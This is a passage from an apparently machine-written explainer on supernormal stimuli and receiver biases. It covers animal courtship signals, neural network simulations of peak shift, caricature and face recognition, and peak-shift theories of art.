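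The symmetry had resulted from rotating the patterns in quarter turns. An animal seldom sees the same pattern at four evenly spaced angles and at none in between. Bullock and Cliff point out that a fish would have to spend much of its time swimming upside down and vertically to be seen that way. A signal seen from all angles is easiest to recognise if its pattern is uniform, so a need to recognise signals from any angle would work against complex symmetry. Their conclusion applies only to this explanation, and they leave open other links between symmetry and the way sensory systems work.

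Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, also found a likely cause of the bright colours. The simulation stored each colour as values between 0 and 1, and reset any mutated value outside that range to the nearer limit. With mutations of the size they describe, a value of 0.9 has about a 37% chance of landing on exactly 1 when it mutates, and a value already at 1 has a 50% chance of staying there. The colours would therefore drift towards the extremes even if the network had no preference among them. The symmetry of the evolved signals also depended on how the model handled noise. When they drew a fresh random value on each occasion, instead of calculating the average effect, the signals were only slightly more symmetrical than random ones.

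Bullock and Cliff compare evolution in a simulation to a gull that sits on a basketball. Simulated creatures evolve to exploit loopholes in the simulation, much as a dummy triggers an animal's response through loopholes in its recognition rule. In one simulated world, creatures moved by banging parts of their bodies together, which worked because the simulated physics did not conserve momentum correctly.

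### Comparing networks with animals

M. S. Dawkins and T. Guilford also objected in 1995 that researchers were basing far-reaching claims on very simple network models. They argued that elaborate models reproduce known properties of real visual systems, but models with only a few cells and connections do not. Their description of the simple models fairly applies to the 370-weight network used to represent a female bird.

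How closely a network needs to resemble a brain depends on the claim. A tiny network can't show how a bird's brain recognises a mate, but it can show that training on a certain task produces a certain bias. Researchers can then test whether animals with the same training have the same bias. For this purpose the network has to predict behaviour, and its resemblance to a brain matters less.

In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) trained small networks on the same discriminations that animals had learned in published experiments and then gave them the same tests. The networks reproduced ordinary generalization, peak shift and the effects of stimulus intensity. These simulations have a firmer basis than the ones with long-tailed birds because the experimenters know how the animals were trained. Ghirlanda and Enquist regard their 2007 results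 on errorless learning and testing histories as a true test of the model, because they had developed it to explain other findings.

Livesey and McLaren agree that models of this type can fit the response curves of trained animals very accurately. In *Modelling Dual-Processes in a Connectionist Network*, Johnson and McLaren (2022) also aimed to simulate the human results, including the loss of the peak during the test.

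Fitting known results does not test the evolutionary claim. Jansson and Enquist (2005), in *Testing the receiver bias hypothesis empirically with 'virtual evolution'*, tested it by replacing the simulated receiver with live chickens that pecked at signals on a touch-sensitive screen. They took the signal each chicken preferred, changed it further in the direction of the preference, and showed it to the next chicken. They did this separately for length, intensity and area.

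All three became considerably exaggerated, beyond what the chickens needed to discriminate accurately. This is the most important finding because it counts against the idea that exaggeration evolves only to make signals easier to tell apart. If that were so, the exaggeration would have stopped once the signals were easy enough to recognise, as the lengthening does in the example of the counting females.

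The experiment answers Dawkins and Guilford's objection better than any larger network could, because it tested real chickens, with all the complexity of their visual systems. But length, intensity and area all add stimulation as they increase, so a version with hue would be a harder test. The signals also appeared on a screen, where no animal had to bear the burden of producing or carrying them, so the experiment can't show how much exaggeration would survive in a bird that has to carry its tail.

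### Where a bias comes from

In the disputes about tails and symmetry, the results depended on the training set. Bullock and Cliff kept the network the same and changed the kind of signal that evolved by changing the angles of view. Kamo also kept the architecture fixed, and whether a longer-winged bird could tie with the correct one depended on the random images.

Another of Kamo's simulations produced a bias that is easy to trace to the training sounds. Most people find certain pairs of notes pleasant, and musicians call these consonant and other pairs dissonant. Natural sounds such as voices contain a basic tone and fainter ones at multiples of its frequency, and the intervals between these tones are nearly all consonant. Kamo and Iwasa trained networks with 37 input cells, one for each semitone over three octaves, to accept such sounds and reject noise. When tested on pairs of pure tones,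 which had not appeared in training, 46 of the 50 networks responded more strongly on average to the consonant pairs.

Kamo and Iwasa trained 100 other networks to accept one consonant interval, the perfect fifth, and to reject one dissonant interval. Only 55 of them favoured the other consonant intervals, which is close to chance. The general preference for consonance therefore came from the whole range of sounds in the first training set.

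Later work on larger networks supports the same conclusion. The networks in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* judged images and gave their confidence in each judgement. After ordinary training, they were more confident when an image's contrast and noise were both high than when both were low, although they were equally accurate. This bias disappeared when the researchers kept the ratio of contrast to noise constant in training, and reversed when they kept contrast constant and varied only the noise. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, only one deep network (a network with many layers) grouped animal-shaped objects with real animals, as people tend to, and the researchers had explicitly trained it to do so.

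These biases concern confidence and categories, so they are only indirect evidence about exaggeration. A direct test would train a deep network on an S+ and a nearby S− and plot its responses well beyond both. Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025), in *Generalization Gradients in Deep Vision Models*, compare models with primate vision by how perceived similarity falls off with distance. This comparison can show whether the response curves have the right shape, but testing for a displaced peak would require training with an S−.

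Other researchers search for the image that activates a network cell most strongly, which is much like letting a signal evolve against a fixed receiver. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) describes a program that shows a cell 20 images at a time, uses the responses to produce the next 20, and continues for 500 generations. The paper calls an image a "super stimulus" if it activates the cell more than any picture in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This is a stricter standard than most animal experiments meet, because the artificial image must beat the best natural one, not just a typical one.

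*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies a similar search to a model that predicts human brain activity from images. The resulting image, an *optimised superstimulus*, raised the predicted response of the brain's face area to about four times the level for a photograph of a face. But the paper compares it with only one photograph and one line drawing, converted to grey. Another face might have produced a much higher predicted response, and only a brain scan could show whether a person's face area would respond as strongly as the model predicts.

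## Receiver biases and exaggerated courtship signals

Courtship signals could become exaggerated, as Jansson and Enquist's on-screen signals did, if females prefer longer tails than any male has and the males with the longest tails leave the most offspring. Biologists call such a preference a *receiver bias*, meaning a tendency to respond more to some forms of a signal than to others, and it can influence how the signal evolves.

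### Widowbird tails

Malte Andersson's 1982 field experiment in Kenya is the classic evidence that females can prefer a trait exaggerated beyond its natural range. Male long-tailed widowbirds, which live in African grassland, grow tails about half a metre long for the breeding season. Among 36 territorial males, Andersson cut some tails to about 14 centimetres and used the pieces to lengthen others by about 25 centimetres. He left some males alone, and cut and reglued the tails of others to control for the effects of handling and glue. He then counted the new nests in each territory.

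Males with lengthened tails gained more new nests than untouched males, males with reglued tails or males with shortened tails. The lengthened tail meets the definition of a supernormal stimulus because it outperformed natural tails and the longest tails were well outside the natural range. Males with shortened tails kept their territories about as well as the others, which suggests that the tail matters more to females than to rivals. The experiment can't show why females have this preference, or whether it evolved before the long tail.

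### Where a bias can come from

A receiver bias may come from the sense organs. If a female's ear is most sensitive to low notes, a low call will stimulate it more than an equally loud high one. Or it may come from another task, such as finding food. A fish that hunts yellow larvae may swim towards a male with a yellow tail. Biologists use the term *sensory trap* for a signal that works by imitating a cue from outside courtship. A bias can also be a by-product of learning, as in peak shift.

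These sources overlap, because selection for finding yellow food may make an eye sensitive to yellow. *Endless forms of sexual selection* instead divides biases into those that arise in the sense organs, in the brain's processing, and in learning or imprinting.

To show that a bias caused a signal, biologists need evidence that the preference came first. They can't test extinct ancestors, so they test living relatives whose males lack the trait. If the females of those species prefer it anyway, they have a hidden preference like those in the neural networks. If their lineage split off before the trait appeared, the simplest explanation is that both lineages inherited the preference from an ancestor without the trait. That explanation could be wrong if the relatives evolved the preference separately, if their ancestors had the trait and lost it, or if the family tree is inaccurate.

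### Túngara frogs

Male túngara frogs of Central America and northern South America call to females at night. Each call starts with a falling "whine", to which a male can add up to seven short "chucks". The whine alone attracts females, but adding one chuck makes a male about five times as attractive (Ryan, 2023, *Sexual Selection and the Animal's Mating Mind*). Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand tested such preferences by releasing a female between two loudspeakers and recording which one she approached. Ryan estimates that her walk would be about 80 metres at human scale, so approaching a speaker is a clear choice (interview in Sridhar, 2017, *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*).

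Ryan and Rand argued that female túngara frogs' ears favour deep chucks, which come from larger males. The part of the ear that handles high notes responds best at about 2.13 kilohertz, below the peak of about 2.55 kilohertz in males' calls in that range. A related species without chucks, *Engystomops coloradorum* (formerly *Physalaemus coloradorum*), has almost the same tuning, at 2.23 kilohertz, so the tuning probably predates the chuck. Ryan and Rand also argued that the preference for chucks is older than the chuck. When they added three túngara chucks to the whine of *E. coloradorum*, females of that species preferred the altered call.

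Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, challenged the second claim. He repeated the test on *E. coloradorum* and two other species without chucks, adding one chuck instead of three, and combined the results with earlier ones:

| Females tested | Do their own males chuck? | Chose call with chuck | Chose call without |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. pustulosus* (túngara frog) | Yes | 3,135 | 527 |
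| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 13 | 2 |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 15 | 7 |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 11 | 7 |
| *E. coloradorum* | No | 11 | 9 |
| *E. randi* | No | 5 | 14 |
| *E.* species D | No | 6 | 13 |
| *Physalaemus enesefae* | No | 12 | 15 |

Only females of species whose males chuck showed a statistically significant preference for chucks, and *E. randi* females significantly preferred the plain call. Ron reconstructed the history of chucks and the preference for them on a family tree. He concluded that the common ancestor of the genus had no such preference, and that chucks and the preference evolved together more than once. He attributes Ryan and Rand's earlier result for *E. coloradorum* to loudness. Three chucks almost double the energy of that species' call, while one adds 29%, and frogs generally prefer calls with more energy. His conclusion about the ancestor also held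 when he used their result in place of his own.

Ron's case is good but less decisive than he suggests. In a test of 20 females, at least 15 must choose the chuck for the result to be significant. If 70% of all females preferred it, a test of that size would miss the preference more than half the time. In the two *E. petersi* populations without chucks, 26 of 40 females chose the chuck, but Ron's main analysis scored both populations as having no preference. His second analysis, which used the proportions instead, estimated that 81% of females preferred the chuck in the ancestor of the branch that includes *E. petersi* and the túngara frog. He accepts that the preference may have evolved before the chuck within that branch. The evidence about the older ancestor is also weak, because Ron had preference data for only half the species in the genus. When he filled the gaps at random, the results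 were inconclusive about whether that ancestor had the preference.

Males of *E. coloradorum* sometimes add a high-pitched suffix to their calls, which Ron distinguishes from a chuck by its structure. The species is therefore a weaker example than it first seemed of a preference for something entirely missing from the natural signal.

The ear's tuning does not fully explain the preference for chucks either. The original idea was that a whine stimulates the low-frequency organ of the ear, while a chuck also stimulates the high-frequency one. But Ron found that calls with chucks had no more energy in the upper range than calls without them, and *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* notes that an artificial chuck containing only low frequencies works as well. In that study, none of the 11 brain regions that responded to the species' calls responded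 more to a whine with a chuck than to a plain whine, though half an hour of calls may have driven both responses to their maximum. More stimulation of the ear can even repel a female, as with *E. randi*. So processing in the brain must also affect the choice.

### Swordtails and auklets

Some fish of the genus *Xiphophorus* are called swordtails because the male's tail fin extends into a long coloured "sword". Others, the platies, have no sword. Alexandra Basolo found that female platies nevertheless prefer males with swords. On the traditional family tree, platies branched off before the sword evolved, and Basolo (1996) concluded in *The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference* that the preference is older than the sword.

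Genetic data have since changed the tree. *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies* (Kang, Schartl and colleagues, 2013) compared DNA from all 26 known species. Its likelihood analyses supported a common ancestor with a sword at 0.92 or more out of 1, under every definition of a sword used. A simpler method, which counts evolutionary changes, sometimes gave ambiguous results but never favoured an ancestor without a sword. Platies may therefore have lost the sword and kept the preference. Losses are common in the group, and *Recurrent evolution of small body size and loss of the sword ornament* used whole genomes to confirm another, in the small species *X. continens*. Males plausibly lose swords more easily than females lose the preference, because a sword also attracts predators, while the preference does females little harm when there are no swords to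 choose.

The better evidence now comes from *Priapella*, a related genus in which no male has a sword but females also prefer sworded males. Basolo (1998), in *Evolutionary change in a receiver bias*, showed that *Priapella olmecae* females respond more strongly to sword length than to body size, so they are not simply choosing larger fish. Preferences also differ between the two genera, so the bias has changed since they separated.

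But Basolo (2002), in *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish*, found that females of *Heterandria bimaculata*, another relative without swords, preferred swordless males. If the common ancestor of all three genera preferred swords, *Heterandria* lost the preference in one change. If the ancestor did not, and *Heterandria* is the closest relative of *Xiphophorus*, the preference must have evolved twice. Counting changes still favours an old preference, but only by one, and a test on one more genus could reverse the result.

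Least auklets like crests even though their own males lack them, which raises the same problem. The preference could be left over from ancestors that had crests. Preference tests can't settle this without a reliable evolutionary history of the crest.

### Preferences carried over from other tasks

About a quarter of the 134 species of estrildid finches, a family of small seed-eating birds, have white dots on their plumage, often in both sexes. Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, tested whether the dots exploit the birds' habit of looking for food. They showed 95 birds of 12 species, one at a time, two printed patterns together, white dots and white stripes, and counted each bird's gazes at each pattern for an hour. Hungry birds aimed about 61.5% of their gazes at the dots. Fed birds aimed 56% at them, which was not reliably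 different from an even split. Males and females did not differ significantly, and it made no clear difference whether a species has dots or eats termites, which are small, pale and round.

An old, shared bias would produce that pattern, and earlier work suggests that the family's common ancestor had no dots. But every bird was hungry on the first day and fed on the second, so the preference may have weakened because the patterns had become familiar, as the red patch did for Tinbergen's gull chicks. Looking at a card is also very different from choosing a mate, and the researchers put the likelihood that the ancestor had the preference seen in hungry birds at only 62%.

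Sea lampreys are a clearer case of a sensory trap. They swim up streams to breed and find suitable ones by the smell of larvae already living there. The smell includes a bile acid called 3kPZS. Mature males also release 3kPZS from their gills, and it draws females to their nests. In other lamprey species, the larvae's smell contains 3kPZS but males do not signal with it, which suggests that the response to larvae came first.

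A female ready to spawn would waste time following the smell to larvae, but larvae also release a second substance, PZS, which cancels the attraction for her. Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, tested whether females that are still migrating also distinguish larvae from males. They released tagged females in a Michigan river that splits around an island, and pumped odours into one or both channels. The migrating females swam towards mixtures of 3kPZS and PZS, both in the proportions typical of larvae and in those typical of males. When each channel had one of the mixtures, they showed no significant preference. With the natural odours, they preferred that of larvae, probably because it contains other attractive substances.

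Only 31 females chose a channel in the direct comparison of the two mixtures, so the test could have missed a moderate preference. Still, the result makes sense, because females about to spawn are worse off if they confuse males with larvae, while for a migrating female either smell indicates a usable stream. For spawning females, a sensory trap has thus become a reliable signal, while the older response has not changed.

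Fissette and colleagues describe how exaggeration evolved differently in splitfin fish. Males have a yellow band on the tail that resembles a damselfly larva, and females that snap at it catch fewer real larvae. Females evolved a higher threshold for responding, and this resistance helped cause males to evolve more exaggerated bands. Eventually females stopped treating the band as food. Because growing the band burdens males, females now seem to use it to judge them.

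### Preferences learned from parents

Vos found that young male zebra finches prefer a beak colour shifted away from their father's. Adult males have red beaks and females orange ones, so the sons favour beaks even less red than their mother's. This preference comes from early learning called *sexual imprinting*.

Ten Cate and Verzijden found the same kind of shift after painting the parents' beaks and later offering the sons females with a wider range of colours. Lynn and colleagues' account of peak shift suggests that this could be useful because it helps the sons avoid courting birds of the wrong sex. If the bias is learned, swapping the parents' colours should reverse it, whereas an inherited preference for orange should persist.

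Each generation learns the bias again, so a more extreme colour becomes the new starting point, as in the counting network that relearned its threshold. If daughters learn in the same way, they should prefer males redder than their father, and the colours of males and females should diverge. But this process works only in species whose young see both parents, and only for features that differ between the parents. Túngara frogs leave their eggs in a foam nest and give them no further care, so females can't learn to like chucks from their parents.

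### Rival accounts

One of two older explanations of extravagant courtship signals is R. A. Fisher's *runaway selection*, in which preference and trait drive each other. If some females happen to prefer long-tailed males, their sons tend to inherit long tails and their daughters the preference, so the genes for both end up in the same families. As long-tailed males win more matings, the preference spreads with the tail, which further increases the advantage of long tails. Runaway selection predicts that trait and preference should change together along the evolutionary tree.

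The other explanation is that the signal is honest. A long tail is a burden, so only a healthy male can grow one, and a female who prefers it gets healthier offspring or a better provider. If so, signal size should track the male's condition, and choosy females should benefit. Burdensome signals can show condition, but Ryan judges that the genetic benefits to offspring are generally small in nature.

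If a preference arose from a receiver bias, it should be older than the trait and shared by relatives that lack the trait. If the preference came from another task, it should also show up in that task. Because this explanation needs no genetic link between preference and trait, *Endless forms of sexual selection* suggests making it the default, which other explanations have to improve on.

Andersson's widowbird results don't distinguish between runaway selection, honest signals and receiver bias, because all three predict that females will choose long tails once the tail has evolved. Ron's frog data are more direct evidence, and they show that chucks and the preference for them changed together, which fits runaway selection or honest signals. But a receiver bias can produce the same pattern if males evolve the trait soon after the preference appears, on the same branch of the evolutionary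 tree. The correlation is also based on eight populations, only two of which have the preference.

In Sridhar's interview, Ryan recalls that Paul Sherman and others at Cornell opposed receiver bias because they saw it as a denial that preferences are adaptations. He answers that a preference can be well adapted to one task and have side effects in another. Receiver bias and adaptive preference can also explain successive stages in the evolution of one signal. The splitfin's yellow band began as a sensory trap and now appears to be an honest signal.

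### What stops exaggeration

Predators limit how exaggerated signals can become. Frog-eating bats find túngara frogs by their calls, and they too are about five times as attracted to calls with chucks. Males therefore add chucks only when competing with other males, although all of them can do so. Growing and carrying a signal also takes energy.

The way females compare males may be another limit. In many tasks, animals judge differences in proportion to size, a regularity known as *Weber's law*:

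ΔI = kI

Here I is the strength of a stimulus, ΔI is the smallest difference an animal can notice, and k is a constant. With k = 0.1, a female can tell a 20-centimetre tail from one 2 centimetres longer, but with a 100-centimetre tail the difference must be 10 centimetres for her to notice it. If every centimetre takes the same resources to grow, a noticeable increase takes five times as many resources for the longer tail.

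Ryan describes a test of female preference in túngara frogs. Females heard pairs of calls with the same whine and different numbers of chucks. The ratio of the two numbers explained 84% of the variation in how strongly females preferred the longer call, and the absolute difference explained only 12%. An extra chuck is therefore harder for females to detect when both calls already have many. The University of Texas at Austin's *Females can place limits on evolution of attractive features in males* (2011) presents this loss of discrimination as a limit on the evolution of longer calls.

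The bats also compare by ratio (74%) more than by difference (8%). Each extra chuck therefore adds less than the one before to both a male's appeal and his danger from bats. Weber's law halts exaggeration only when some other drawback, such as energy use, keeps increasing.

A strong signal can also frighten the receiver, as the largest dummy eggs frightened herring gulls. MacGillavry, Spezie and Fusani point out in *When less is more* (2023) that many males hold back part of their display. Male satin bowerbirds display less intensely in response to a female's posture, and females that are not startled tend to prefer the more intense displays. Researchers still don't know whether intense displays startle females because they resemble forced mating or because any sudden movement would startle them.

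Visual illusions may also fail to make males more attractive to females. Male great bowerbirds arrange stones and shells by size in front of the bower, the structure from which females watch. According to Ryan, the resulting illusion may make the male look larger, and males' mating success in the wild is consistent with this. But Bateson, Tovée and colleagues (2014) found in *Humans are not fooled by size illusions in attractiveness judgements* that an illusion of size need not change attraction. They showed 60 students photographs of women of medium build standing between two thinner or two heavier women. The students judged the middle woman thinner when her neighbours were heavier, but no more attractive, although small real differences in build did affect attractiveness. A second experiment with 96 students gave the same result.

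The illusion was weak, so its effect on attractiveness might have been too small to detect. However, the neighbours affected the two kinds of judgement differently in both experiments, which suggests that people partly discount the neighbours. A female bowerbird watches from a spot the male has built for her, and she may have less opportunity to correct for what she sees.

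## Caricature, face recognition and art

Cartoonists exaggerate faces much as experimenters exaggerate eggs and bills. A *caricature* is an image that exaggerates how one face or object differs from the average. People can often name a politician from a few exaggerated lines, although no real face looks like the drawing. A caricature might therefore be a supernormal stimulus for the rule we use to recognise a face.

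### Average, subtract, enlarge

In the early 1980s Susan Brennan wrote a program that draws caricatures to order. It represents each face by 169 points joined into 37 lines, which an operator traces from a photograph. The program lines up the pupils with those of an average face, measures how far each point lies from the matching point on the average, and enlarges all these differences by the same proportion k:

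caricature = average + (1 + k) × (face − average)

If the average nose is 50 mm long and the average mouth 52 mm wide, a man with a 54 mm nose and a 50 mm mouth differs from the average by +4 mm and −2 mm. A 50% caricature (k = 0.5) increases these differences to +6 mm and −3 mm, giving a 56 mm nose and a 49 mm mouth. A negative k moves the face towards the average and produces an *anticaricature*. At k = −0.5, the nose is 52 mm and the mouth 51 mm. Both images are equally far from the real face, but the caricature looks less like other people's faces than the anticaricature does.

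### When exaggeration helps

In *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987) tested the program on faces their participants knew. Twenty Stanford graduate students saw drawings of 18 people from their own department, six of each kind in the table, and had up to a minute to name each one.

| Drawing | Correctly named | Typical time to name |
|---|---|---|
| 50% caricature | 33% | 3.2 seconds |
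| Accurate tracing | 38% | 6.4 seconds |
| 50% anticaricature | 27% | 12.3 seconds |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the differences in time were statistically reliable. The times cover only correct answers, though, so they are based on about two drawings of each kind per student.

The students then ranked seven versions of each face, from −75% to +75%, by how good a likeness they were. The version they ranked first was exaggerated by about 16% on average. The nearest drawings to that figure were the accurate tracing and the 25% caricature, which they rated about equally. By contrast, twenty undergraduates who had never met these people compared the drawings with photographs, and rated the accurate tracing 4.12 out of 7, the 25% anticaricature 3.75 and the 25% caricature 3.29.

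These results don't show that caricatures are supernormal, because the students were never asked to name real faces, which are the natural stimulus. Rhodes and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people recognised 90% of photographs of famous people, 47% of detailed line drawings and 23% of outlines. Their own tracings contained about as much detail as the outlines, and lacked shading and hair colour. A caricature could easily be more recognisable than such a tracing but less recognisable than a photograph.

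Later researchers distorted photographs instead and found a smaller advantage for caricatures. Benson and Perrett (1991), in *Perception and Recognition of Photographic Quality Facial Caricatures*, used seven famous faces and found that the best likeness was exaggerated by only 4.4%. Itz, Schweinberger and Kaufmann (2016), in *Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions*, review other photographic studies in which people preferred the true photograph or a slight anticaricature. In one of these studies, exaggerating the shape of a face improved accuracy only when the photograph appeared for 33 milliseconds.

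In a later, larger test by Itz and colleagues, 31 participants had a second and a half to decide whether a face was familiar. The photographs showed 96 famous people and 96 strangers, with the shape, the colour or both exaggerated by up to 45%. Exaggerating the shape of famous faces by 45% did not help, as accuracy changed from 91.5% to 90.1% and response time from 656 to 651 milliseconds. For strangers, correct "unfamiliar" answers rose from 97.7% to 98.3%, and the researchers concluded that exaggerated shape helps people process unfamiliar faces.

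The signal detection figures suggest a more mundane reading, that people may have been slightly more inclined to call any distorted face unfamiliar. Discriminability, d′, did not rise (3.41 for the undistorted photographs and 3.36 for the 45% caricatures), while the threshold for calling a face familiar moved from 0.19 to 0.26. The changes are small enough that either reading could be wrong.

Exaggeration seems to help most when the picture or the viewer's eyesight is poor. *Improving face identity perception in age-related macular degeneration via caricaturing* reports that people with mild vision loss from macular degeneration, which damages central vision, told faces apart better when the faces were caricatured. The gain was as large as in young adults with normal sight. About half of the patients with worse vision also benefited. The task measured how different the faces looked, so it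 is not yet known whether caricaturing would help patients recognise more of their friends.

### Three explanations

One explanation starts from *norm-based coding*, the idea that we code faces by how they differ from an average. If memory also exaggerates those differences, a caricature matches the stored face better than an accurate picture does. Rhodes and colleagues leaned towards this explanation because the advantage appeared only for people the viewers knew, whose faces had had time to become exaggerated in memory. But if memory held a caricature of a friend, a caricatured photograph should look most like the friend, and in the photographic studies it usually doesn't.

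The second explanation is that most faces lie fairly near the average, so moving a picture away from the average also moves it away from most other faces. This does not require memory to exaggerate faces. Suppose a viewer knows three faces that differ along a single measurement. Face A is at 0, the average, B is at 1 and C is at 2. Suppose also that a picture's match with each stored face falls off with distance as a bell curve of width 1, and that the viewer recognises C faster when C's share of the total match is larger.

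| Picture of C | Match with A | Match with B | Match with C | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticaricature, at 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 42% |
| Accurate, at 2 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 57% |
| Caricature, at 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 71% |

The caricature matches C less well than the accurate picture does, but it matches the others much less well. This would explain why people choose accurate pictures when they judge likeness with a photograph beside them, since other remembered faces don't matter then. In this example C's share keeps growing however far the picture moves, much as the bee's best flower was the most extreme one when only two types existed. There is a limit once the viewer can also conclude that the picture shows nobody they know.

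*Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes* cites two findings as evidence for norm-based coding. People remember unusual unfamiliar faces better than typical ones, and they recognise caricatures at least as well as accurate pictures and better than anticaricatures. But the crowding account also predicts both findings, because an unusual face has few close neighbours in memory, so the findings don't distinguish between the two explanations.

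The third explanation is peak shift. Learning to know a face means learning to tell it from similar ones, so the similar faces act as S− and shift the strongest response past the learned face, away from them. This explanation is close to the crowding account and often makes the same predictions, because the similar faces usually lie on the side nearer the average.

Caricature and peak shift should change a man's face in opposite ways if he has a brother with the same nose and an even narrower mouth, 47 millimetres wide. A caricature narrows the man's mouth because it is narrower than average, while peak shift away from the brother should widen it. If his wife, who sees both men daily, found a picture with a slightly wider mouth quickest to recognise, that would favour peak shift over any account in which the average is the only reference point.

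### Training people on one face against another

Researchers have produced peak shift with faces in the laboratory. They used a computer to blend two faces into a graded series, then trained people to respond to one face in the series but not to a similar one. When tested on the whole series, people responded most strongly to a face beyond the target, farther from the one they had learned to reject. The researchers concluded that caricatures are not special and benefit from the same shift.

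A second group of researchers used photographs of real people and never showed the same person twice. Twenty students attended to the distance from the tip of the nose to the chin, as a share of the length of the face. The rewarded faces had average proportions, with a share of about 0.36. For half the students, the unrewarded faces had a share of 0.315 or less, and for the others, 0.405 or more. In both groups, responses shifted away from the unrewarded faces. This could be an area shift rather than a peak shift, but it shows that the effect carries over to people the students had never seen.

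In a third experiment, the faces ranged from naturally asymmetrical to symmetrical, and S+ was halfway between the two. The peak moved towards symmetry when the asymmetrical face was S−, and towards asymmetry when the symmetrical face was S−. The shift was clearer in the group average than in individuals.

Caricaturing also improves the accuracy of deep networks that recognise faces, as Elson, Schluppeck and Johnston (2023) note in *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex*. These networks are trained to separate many similar faces, so the crowding and peak-shift accounts both apply to them, and the benefit evidently doesn't depend on anything peculiar to human memory. *CaricHarmony (2026)* instead uses a network to draw caricatures by combining a person's photograph with an exaggerated sketch. In the examples, the person stays recognisable even when the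 sketch is extreme, but this doesn't test whether a network recognises the caricature more readily than the photograph.

### Neurons that respond to faces

Monkeys have patches of brain tissue in which most cells respond to faces. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the formula for how such a cell responds:

r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₀

Here r is the firing rate, each f is a feature of the face, each c is the cell's weight for that feature, and c₀ is a constant. The weights define the cell's preferred direction, or *axis*.

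The man's nose and mouth can illustrate how caricature affects such cells. They differ from the average by +4 and −2, and c₀ is 20. These values are invented.

| Weights (nose, mouth) | Real face | 50% caricature |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1 | 30 | 35 |
| 1, 2 | 20 | 20 |
| −1, 1 | 14 | 11 |

Some cells fire more for the caricature, some fire less, and some fire at the same rate. The overlap model of peak shift has the same geometry, since its score also rises linearly as a stimulus moves away from S−.

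Recordings from monkeys support much of this. Elson and colleagues describe firing that rises steadily along a cell's preferred axis, falls on the opposite side of the average, and does not change when a face varies at right angles to the axis. In one set of recordings, researchers showed nine steps from an average face, through a particular person's face, to a 160% version of it, and firing increased almost in proportion. Some cells also respond least to the average face and more to faces on either side of it. This V-shaped pattern appears about 100 milliseconds later, and seems to come from cells inhibiting one another when the average face excites many of them at once.

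Recordings from monkey cells are weaker evidence about human face recognition than they appear. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, reject the claim that these recordings "cracked the code" of individual face recognition. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that a cell's preferred axis changes about 100 milliseconds after a face appears. Before the switch, the axis is suited to telling faces from other objects, so a strong early response to a caricature may mean only that the caricature is clearly a face.

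Elson and colleagues scanned nine people as they looked at faces exaggerated far beyond the natural range. Activity rose consistently with exaggeration in areas that respond to objects, but not in the face areas. The result in the face areas is compatible with the axis formula, because a scanner averages over many cells, and increases in some can cancel decreases in others. It fits less well with the V-shaped pattern, which would produce a rise.

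### Art as exaggeration

In *The Science of Art (1999), Ramachandran and Hirstein* propose that much of art works by peak shift. Their argument has four steps:

1. Train a rat to choose a rectangle with sides in the ratio 3:2 over a square, and it will respond even more to a rectangle of 4:1. It has learned a rule, "rectangularity", and no particular shape.
2. A cartoonist does something similar in subtracting the average face from Richard Nixon's and enlarging the difference. The drawing is then more like Nixon than Nixon is.
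3. Artists enlarge differences of other kinds. A South Indian bronze of the goddess Parvati exaggerates what distinguishes a woman's body from a man's. Other sculptures exaggerate posture, and the painter Boucher exaggerated the pink of women's skin.
4. The enlarged image drives the brain mechanisms that respond to the real thing harder than the real thing does, including the limbic system, which handles emotion. The viewer feels this as the power of the work.

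They sum this up as "All art is caricature", and add at once that it isn't literally true. For abstract art, where nobody can name what the artist has exaggerated, they turn to the gull chick's rod. A cubist painting may excite cells that code basic forms, for reasons as obscure to us as the rod's appeal is to an onlooker. (They describe the rod as brown with red stripes, and Scientific American's *Extreme Function*, Ramachandran's later popular account, makes it yellow with red stripes. Tinbergen's was red with white ones.)

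The rat example is the weakest part of the paper's argument. The paper cites no experiment, and the commentary *Peak shift, prototypicality and aesthetic preference* objects that a real rat would probably show no peak shift, because a square and a 3:2 rectangle are too different. A rat rewarded for responding to a 1,000-hertz tone would show peak shift if the unrewarded tone were 950 hertz, but not if it were 500. The commentary still accepts the paper's main point.

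The rat might still prefer the long rectangle, since rats in another experiment lingered by a panel twice as long as the one they knew. But length adds stimulation, and responses to added stimulation often keep rising whatever the S− is. Peak shift would then be the wrong explanation for the preference.

A harder problem is that the baseline for judging exaggeration changes with each example. For Nixon it is the average face, for Parvati the male body, and for a new movement in art the style of an earlier one. Ramachandran and Hirstein choose the baseline after looking at the work, so almost any departure from realism can count as a peak shift. *Neuroaesthetics*, which applies peak shift to cosmetic treatment of the face, adds that slight enlargement of attractive features pleases people and too much repels them. That is plausible, but the theory fits either reaction unless something else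 determines how much is too much.

Recognising something quickly is also different from liking it. The pigeons pecked to get food, and the Stanford students were naming colleagues. A cartoon of Nixon is easy to recognise, but few people find it beautiful. Symmetry goes with attractiveness, yet in the symmetry experiment training moved the peak towards asymmetrical faces as readily as towards symmetrical ones, depending on which face was S−.

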